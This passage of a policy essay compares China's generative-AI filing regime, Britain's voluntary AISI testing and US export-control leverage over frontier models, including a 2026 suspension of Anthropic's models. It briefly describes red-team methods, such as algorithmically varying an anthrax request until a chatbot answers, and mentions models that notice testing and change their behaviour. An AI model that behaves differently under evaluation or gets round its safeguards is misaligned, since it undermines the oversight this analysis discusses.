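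But journalists heard much the same from other people. The Wall Street Journal reported that most generative models in China needed CAC approval before release. The Financial Times, in an article excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported that the CAC had forced companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to undergo a review of their models.

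Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Another Wall Street Journal report, carried by Magzter, said the rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025 ensured that chatbots could pass an ideological test before going public. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) says that Apple got permission in July 2026 to offer its AI features in China, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners. Apple had launched them in the United States nearly two years earlier. It needed Chinese partners as well as approval, so the regulator may not account for the whole delay, but a company that only had to register would not have needed to wait for approval.

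Zhang's description fits parts of the system. The older algorithm filing is mostly a formality, and an application built on a filed model only has to register. The CAC has also tried to make the process easier. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the procedure and reduce companies' costs. These changes may shorten the wait, but there is no sign that the CAC has given up its power to withhold acceptance.

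For new models intended for the public, Sheehan's reading is better. Filing works as a licence, but it gives applicants less protection than licensing normally does. The Hangzhou company did not know why it had failed, and a company whose filing is still pending has no formal refusal to challenge.

### Growing numbers and invisible refusals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 for June 2026. The latest official count is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

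| End of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Singer and Sheehan see the earlier part of this increase as a sign that the government had become more confident that it could control what chatbots say. Companies had also had time to learn what regulators wanted.

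Most of these services are not frontier models. Local governments compete to attract AI companies, and Qian found that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Some companies may have filed a modest model mainly for the money.

The list also leaves out much of what happens at the frontier, because a filing covers a family of models. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, released its V3 and R1 models under a single entry. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing, although leading developers update their models many times a year. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, so officials may well look at important updates. But nothing in the public record shows that they test each new version before its release, and a later version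 may be far more capable than the one they tested.

The CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. One lawyer explained that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, although some may have to keep trying for a long time. Outsiders have tried to estimate how many models are missing from the list. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public, and other developers may not have applied yet.

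The government's leverage is hard to measure because the public never hears about a chatbot that a company abandons after three rounds of testing, or a feature it removes before applying because it expects officials to object. The published record therefore probably understates how often the procedure changes what developers do. It also doesn't show how much of a five-month wait a company spent fixing its model and how much it spent in a queue.

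### Services that never filed

Filing gives the government leverage only if it is hard to do business without having filed. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, warns clients that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it. The CAC also tells providers to prominently display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so anyone can see when one is missing.

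The CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by the end of its first phase, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). At the end of June, the official lists contained fewer than 1,600 filed services and registered applications. The campaign's total covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing, but it suggests that many products reach users before officials find a problem with them.

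Small developers have the best chance of avoiding the rules, because they can open a website, attract some users and then close it. A company like Alibaba or Baidu cannot hide a chatbot with millions of users, and the CAC could order it to suspend a service it had spent heavily on. The filing requirement is therefore probably most effective against the companies most likely to build a frontier model. Individuals can be at risk too. Yin and colleagues cite the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, whom prosecutors charged over pornographic content the AI generated.

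### Why make the launch wait?

The best argument for the Chinese design is that the government can hold up a release by doing nothing. A US official worried about a reported result had to find another legal power before the release, but a CAC official can just not accept the filing. The developer then has to solve the problem, and it has the technical knowledge and a strong commercial reason to do so quickly.

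The Chinese government also runs its own tests on the model, as Sunak wanted Britain to do, but in China a bad result can delay the launch. Officials don't have to trust a company's summary of its own results, and they see the model while it is still easy to change.

Because the procedure rests more on practice than on detailed law, the CAC can adjust it quickly. Singer and Sheehan point out that the agency's staff had learned from earlier work on recommendation algorithms what information was useful and which interventions were technically possible. The CAC added the more demanding filing within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when most governments were still discussing what to do. This flexibility also creates uncertainty for companies, as it did for the one in Hangzhou.

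China offers good evidence that a country can make developers wait for their filings to be accepted before a public launch and still have a strong AI industry, which critics of licensing often warn it would cripple. China has accepted more than 1,200 services in about three years, and its developers make the best open-weight models in the world. Singer and Sheehan judge that DeepSeek's R1 had already put Chinese models at the global frontier in early 2025.

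China's experience is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government required permission to train a model, because the Chinese procedure starts only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. Developers can also make waiting less of a burden by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. And the Chinese authorities have chosen to be fairly lenient. People familiar with their thinking told the Wall Street Journal that the authorities did not want to regulate too much, for fear of holding back innovation.

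A more serious objection is that officials mainly use the procedure to censor political speech. Its defenders can reply that the same procedure would work for other dangers. The CAC already has access to models before launch and can keep them off the market. To stop a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would need different tests and the experts to run them, but probably no new legal power.

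## The case for voluntary testing: the UK after Bletchley

The British government made testing voluntary because it hoped to get closer and earlier access to the models than a regulator could. Testers at its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, can only tell the developer about a problem, whereas Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market if they are unhappy with its answers.

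### What the companies agreed to

The ten countries at the Bletchley testing session were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In the chair's statement, which the UK Government published the same day, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. The tests were to cover risks to national security, safety and society, and to take place before and after release.

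No company promised in that statement to hand over a model. The participants did not settle when testers would get access, what kind of access it would be, or what would happen if a developer refused. Each government's main role was to see that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, so under that wording the US government had the better claim to test their models. The UK had to rely on weaker passages about protecting citizens wherever a model is in use and sharing results between governments.

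Sunak used firmer language in his closing speech, describing a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, also presented the statement as an agreed plan. But it quoted Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warning that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

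In 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given AISI access to their models before release. The AI Safety Newsletter took this to mean that the companies' commitments had fallen through. In *RobertM's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, RobertM wrote that he had found no published text in which a named company agreed to submit future models to AISI. He thought the wording looked carefully chosen to avoid such a commitment. Another user replied that many people in AI policy, including some at AISI, had said that the companies did make such commitments. The user argued that if the companies knew officials believed this, they should have corrected them.

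*Safety first?* (2024), an article by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, states as fact that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to pre-release access.

RobertM seems to be right about the published record. When AISI opened, the UK Government wrote that it "will seek" the same access for the new institute that companies had pledged to the taskforce. Officials would be unlikely to have written that if the companies had already agreed. The companies may have promised more in private, but nobody has published the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company broke its word, which weakens embarrassment as the only sanction a voluntary system has.

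### Staff, money and computers

The technology investor Ian Hogarth began leading the taskforce in June 2023. He recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived. Within a year he had more than 30 technical staff and was opening an office in San Francisco, near many of the companies whose models they tested.

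By May 2026 AISI had about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper put AISI's government backing at £360 million. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million that year. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 at AISI, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. The government also promised AISI priority access to computing power on a national research network that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol.

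Even so, AISI cannot test every model. In a February 2024 account of its methods, it said it chooses models by their likely risk, which it judges from factors such as training compute and how widely available they will be (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

### How a test works

AISI tests for the dangers that the government named when it launched the institute, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, weak safeguards and loss of human control. It tests models' autonomy, or how well they can act without supervision, including whether they could copy themselves. It also studies harms to society, including whether a model can change people's beliefs.

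The cheapest method is a set of questions that software can put to any model. Experts write a marking guide, a language model grades the answers, and staff check its grades against those of human experts. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, AISI found that language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These scores show that models are improving, but they do not measure what a criminal could do with one.

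Other tests are closer to real use. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to score. Experts also question models freely. In "human uplift" studies, AISI compares people who do a task using a model with people who do it using only existing tools such as web search. These studies come closest to measuring the added danger, but they are slow and need careful design.

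The testers check safeguards by acting as attackers. Reporters from The New York Times watched four testers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, the testers used an algorithm to send thousands of variations of the request until it answered.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, describes three levels of testing. A worrying result at one level triggers the next.

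| Level | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Attacks designed for the particular model, some questioning by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

AISI described these levels as an ideal it was still working towards. A model that caused concern at every level could need more than a month of testing, so a developer that gives it access a week before launch will get little beyond the light version. To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts the report before it receives the model. It also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody had worked out how similar the proxy would have to be.

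### What testers need to see

A tester with an ordinary account sees roughly what a customer sees. AISI's 2024 article argues that good testing requires more:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones
- the ability to turn other safeguards on and off
- access for fine-tuning, to find out what further training brings out
- discussions with the developer's own testers, and their results

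The helpful-only version matters because refusals hide a model's ability to answer dangerous questions. In an invented example, a chatbot correctly answers 4 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen, while its helpful-only version answers 70. The danger then depends almost entirely on the safeguards, because anyone who gets round them can get most of the answers. If the helpful-only version also answers only 4, weak safeguards matter much less.

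Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. AISI's 2024 list does not mention access to this reasoning, but the case for it has grown. AISI studies whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour, and the reasoning can reveal this when the answer does not.

The developer decides how much access AISI gets. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that access usually meant sending prompts through a programming interface, with no view of the training data. In 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how companies trained their leading models. Developers can also record the questions that testers send, so AISI wants guarantees that they won't.

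### What happens to the findings

AISI keeps the details of its methods secret so that developers cannot train models to pass its tests. It gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and only staff who need the information can see it. Anyone can use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, to build and run tests, but AISI does not release everything it runs on the software. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article by the US think tank CEPA, is therefore only partly right to praise AISI for publishing its methods and findings on Inspect.

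AISI gives its findings first to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI also shares some results with government agencies, including those responsible for national security, which can prepare for an attack even if the developer changes nothing.

The public sees less than the AI Safety Institute (AISI) does, because the institute aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on commercial, sensitive and national security information. Its policy did not mention a veto for developers, but AISI has no statutory power to publish a company's information over the company's objections, and a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model from testing.

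AISI also cannot demand access to a model or delay a launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as highly effective but points out that it relies on companies' goodwill. Other governments can obstruct testing too. In October 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House had blocked British testing of advanced US models and then reversed the decision.

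### The argument for cooperation

Voluntary testing could start at once. AISI took over the taskforce's researchers, and by early 2024 it had tested a frontier model before its release. At that point, Parliament would probably still have been debating a bill. The US order also took effect quickly, but it gave officials only the companies' own accounts of their models and no chance to test them.

Supporters also argue that a government needs expertise before it can write good rules, and the experience of China and the US supports them. The first Chinese draft set a standard of truth and accuracy that no model could meet, and developers could avoid the American compute threshold by changing a model's design. A department with one AI researcher would probably have made similar mistakes. In his 2024 progress report, Hogarth warned that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation.

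This is a good argument for waiting, but it does not settle how long to wait. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a middle course, giving ministers interim powers while the science of testing matured. AISI could then have kept learning with some legal backing for its requests.

The strongest argument for the British design is that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. A company that gives a regulator a version of its model without safeguards may be supplying evidence against itself. AISI cannot fine the company or stop a launch, so the company risks less by being open. CEPA adds that AISI's recruits from Google DeepMind and other developers helped build trust. It reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models before deployment. In April 2026 AISI was the only government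 body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had decided was too dangerous to release publicly.

AISI can also pass on warnings that competition law and trade secrets make it hard for rival developers to share directly. The government's founding paper suggested that AISI could be a trusted intermediary between them.

The comparison with China supports part of this claim. Lawyers' descriptions suggest that Chinese officials test a chatbot through accounts much like a customer's. AISI can get deeper access, including a model without safeguards and conversations with the engineers who tested it. But Chinese providers must explain their training data to inspectors, something AISI's partners do not do. Companies seem to tell AISI more about how a model behaves than about how they made it.

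Finally, Britain might not have been able to require the companies to submit to testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law could not easily force a Californian company to let testers in London examine an unreleased model.

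This argument is weaker than it looks, because Britain could have compelled some access to models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making such access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. China uses its market as leverage in much the same way. But the UK market is far smaller than China's, and a developer might respond by helping the government less, or by launching late in Britain or not at all. The condition also wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally abroad.

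### Can AISI afford to offend a developer?

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out the main objection in May 2024, under the heading "Testing without teeth". It had interviewed dozens of people who worked on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. Many of them thought current practices served companies better than they served regulators or the public.

One problem is that the developer chooses what the testers see. A company could submit one version of a model and sell another, which the institute called a "bait-and-switch". Even small changes to a model can affect its safety in unpredictable ways. A company could also train a model on known test questions, which would raise its score without making it safer.

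The deeper problem is that an AI developer can launch a model even after a bad result from AISI, whereas a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing is only meaningful if the law also gives someone the power to withhold approval. It wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute repeated the argument in July 2026 and called for a dedicated regulator.

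AISI's description of its limits answers some of this criticism. In 2024 it called itself a "secondary check" and thought the science was too young for certification. That weakens the comparison with medicines, because a drug regulator knows what a successful trial looks like, whereas nobody had agreed what test result should keep an AI model off the market. AISI's secret test questions also make it harder for a company to train a model specifically to pass.

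Testing can be useful even without the power to block a release. A developer may not know about a weakness until AISI finds it, and may be glad to fix it. But AISI's caution about what its tests can prove doesn't make it independent of developers. It needs their permission to see their next models, so it has a reason to be gentle about the current ones. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens, because much of AISI's work is private.

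AISI has taken some precautions, such as Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, selling his stake after he joined the government. Still, the former company staff who help AISI win developers' trust may also share the developers' assumptions, and some may hope to return to the industry. By September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies.

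This dependence probably matters more when a developer would lose more by acting on a finding. A developer can often improve a filter in a few days, and doing so avoids a scandal. It loses far more by postponing a launch while rivals release their own models, and it has little reason to do so if it believes its model is safe enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

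## The case that leverage comes from other powers, such as export controls

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to sell, and the model went offline the same evening. The Commerce Department brought this about through export law, which restricts sending goods, software and technology abroad or giving foreigners access to them. It did so without a reporting duty, a filing system or a testing agreement.

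The episode is the best evidence for a fourth view, that the 2023 designs mattered less than the general powers a state already has over companies in its territory. A government can restrict a company's exports, forbid its sale to a foreign buyer and prosecute those who disobey, without a law on AI. It can use these powers even against a developer that has sent every report and passed every test. On this view, developers also take friendly requests seriously because they know what officials could do next.

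### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to use in defending software against attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through this programme.

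US officials already knew Fable 5 from testing it before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and their report reached the Trump administration.

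On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which drew on a Bloomberg report about the letter.

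The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. He had considered the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people, and found the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it had few users and officials knew who they were. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable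 5 worldwide the next day.

### What the government got

Anthropic added a new safety classifier to Fable 5 before the model returned, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model answers those instead.

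The company also made four commitments:

- to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set up teams for joint research with the government and give it computing power for tests
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

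The shutdown is unusually clear evidence of leverage because Anthropic obeyed the order on the same day it publicly objected to it. The company said a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The commitments are weaker evidence. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing before release for nearly two years and might have expanded that work without the order. None of the four commitments gives the government a veto over a release. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a further promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios found no explanation of that promise in the letter.

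It is also unclear how much the change improved safety. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model it tested, including one of its own small models, could reproduce the most serious result. Anthropic had an interest in finding the weakness minor, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department took a model off the market over a fault that its own experts did not find alarming.

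OpenAI's experience suggests that the order affected more than one company. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit the release. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), quotes an unnamed developer's announcement from the same day that fits this account. The developer had shown its models to the government in advance and accepted a limited release as a "short-term step" towards a wider one.

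No comparable order to OpenAI is public, so the company appears to have agreed to a request. It had good reason to agree, because Anthropic had lost its best product in a single evening two weeks earlier. OpenAI may also have had other reasons, since an executive order of 2 June had just invited developers to cooperate with the government on new releases. The timing fits the fourth view but does not prove it.

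### How an "is informed" letter works

Under US export law, the Commerce Department normally publishes rules on which items need a licence, and for which countries and buyers. It can also send an "is informed" letter to a single company. After that, the company legally needs a licence for the exports named in the letter, even if the published rules did not require one. The department does not have to publish the letter, so other companies may never learn of it.

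Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to US firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, sometimes before introducing a public rule. Those earlier letters concerned particular customers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

It covered foreigners inside the United States through an older concept called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to France. This is why Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use the models.

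Early accounts differ on the letter's legal basis. Just Security, writing before the text was known, thought the department had probably relied on its power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's later analysis of the letter shows that Lutnick relied on two other provisions:

- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security
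- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, named the same provisions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The basis was therefore military intelligence rather than weapons of mass destruction.

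These provisions may not cover a chatbot. Mayer Brown points out that export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not specify what else. It also notes that a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 had covered model weights, but nobody had treated a model itself as a controlled technology.

Another difficulty is that most users never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

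Finally, the military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, while the letter also required a licence for Canadian or Japanese users. Mayer Brown accepts that a model so good at finding software flaws could interest foreign spies, but found no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued within weeks, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic itself complied at once and negotiated rather than wait for a court ruling, as most companies would when the alternative is a criminal charge. A government can therefore gain leverage from a power that a court might later reject.

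### Why the government acted, and what critics said

Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. The consultancy RANE (2026) reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China getting access to Mythos 5. Anthropic denies that the weakness exposed any of Mythos's special abilities, but it agrees that those abilities are dangerous. It says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

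The best defence of the order is that officials had to decide before they could be sure. If the safeguards on a public model had failed badly, attackers could have used it within hours, and a hearing would have taken weeks. The government could restore access later but could not undo a break-in at a power company. Secrecy was also defensible, because a public explanation might have told attackers where to look.

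That argument justifies hiding the details from the public but not from the developer. Anthropic says officials described the weakness to it only orally. A company cannot quickly repair a fault that nobody has explained. The government's experts could have briefed it under their existing testing arrangements.

The lack of a standard is a more lasting problem. The four members of Congress asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had judged other developers' models in the same way, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the fault before ordering it to act. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls. Other developers needed the same answers, since any model's safeguards can fail. Anthropic argued that a rule against every narrow jailbreak would stop all frontier developers from releasing new models.

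In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. Just Security noted that this history had led to speculation about a political motive, because the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. The order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's earlier policy. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had promised to rescind Biden's export rule on chips and model weights because it would stifle innovation.

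There is also evidence against this suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, OpenAI also had to narrow a release, and Lutnick lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Fortune quotes him as saying that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could fit either explanation. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was based on security or a grudge.

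Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is close to asking for a licensing system. A frontier developer might reasonably prefer such a system because it would know the test in advance and its competitors would face the same test.

### Where the power ran out

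Export law is a poor fit for a danger that has little to do with nationality. An American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. They lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that learned to verify nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, including any who would misuse the model.

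The order also worked because Anthropic still controlled the model. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could not have recalled the copies. The order cut off allies as well as adversaries, and Axios reported that losing access weakened the allies' cyber capabilities.

The fourth view also underrates how much officials depended on other people's knowledge. They acted on a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found, and CAISI's testers checked the repair. Export law gave the Commerce Department the power to stop the model, but not the knowledge to decide when to use that power or when the danger had passed. Knowledge without power had not been enough either, since the thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not led anyone to delay it.

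### China's Announcement No. 48

The Chinese government also has strong powers outside its filing system. The journalist Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts the case of Manus, a Chinese company that became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

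The Chinese government stopped the sale of Manus, a company based in Singapore, to an American buyer. It could do this because Manus had developed its technology in China. The case shows that a government can keep leverage over a company that moves abroad. But it concerned who owned the technology, and nothing suggests that officials asked Manus to change how its agent worked.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries have revised this catalogue several times since 2001, so they did not need a new AI law.

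Rong explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of these tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the same figure as in Biden's order
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The extra tests cover models that a compute threshold misses. For example, a model with two trillion parameters might use only 50 billion of them for each token and be trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate, which is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the parameter test would still cover it.

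According to Rong's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its abilities put it in the top ten. Under the ranking test, a model could drop out of the controls just because foreign developers released better ones. The test also measures a model's value more directly than its danger.

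Separate rules cover a model's training data and uses, whatever its size. Developers could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important" data. They also could not export high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The ministry's reasons are partly about safety. Its spokesperson said that attackers could use some of the listed technologies, such as AI that writes and varies malicious code, against sensitive systems, and that national security might suffer if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained them. The stated aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, also presents the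 draft as a way to stop core technologies from leaving China, which is a commercial and strategic aim as well as a safety one.

The exceptions are broad. Technology that is already public, for example because a developer has published the weights, stays outside the catalogue. Future open releases would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as close to letting the company export as soon as it reports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. A company would generally need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but it could get one automatically for its own cloud.

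Lutnick treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas the Chinese ministries would control the transfer of the technology but not its remote use.

| | US letter to Anthropic | China's Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anthropic | Any company exporting a listed technology |
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet a published test |
| Remote use from abroad | Licence needed | No licence needed |
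| Duty at the start | Get a licence or cut off access | Register the export |
| Text | Private | Public |

### Registering an export

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirements for the newly listed technologies were still a proposal.

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October: companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports already under way, and it is separate from the CAC's registration of applications. A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must report the recipient, the recipient's country, the intended use and the expected price.

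Within a week, two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the registrations and said both companies had completed open releases and overseas licensing. Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some models the company has not yet released.

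AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but the announcement requires only registration. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. For now the duty resembles reporting under the US order, since a company can carry on after telling the government about a technology. Officials learn about some models before their release and can use that information when they decide what to license.

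The registrations show that the ministries can make leading developers complete paperwork quickly, but not that DeepSeek or MiniMax delayed a model, added a safeguard or withheld anything. The main account of the registrations comes from a state-linked outlet with an interest in reassuring foreign customers. Companies also had some influence on officials. Lawyers who took part in the earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted the draft after companies raised concerns.

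The threat of restrictions may matter more than the paperwork. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of open models, although it is not doing so. The generous treatment of open releases is a policy choice, and the ministries can change the catalogue again. A developer that plans to publish its next model's weights now has to consider whether the licence will still be automatic when the model is ready.

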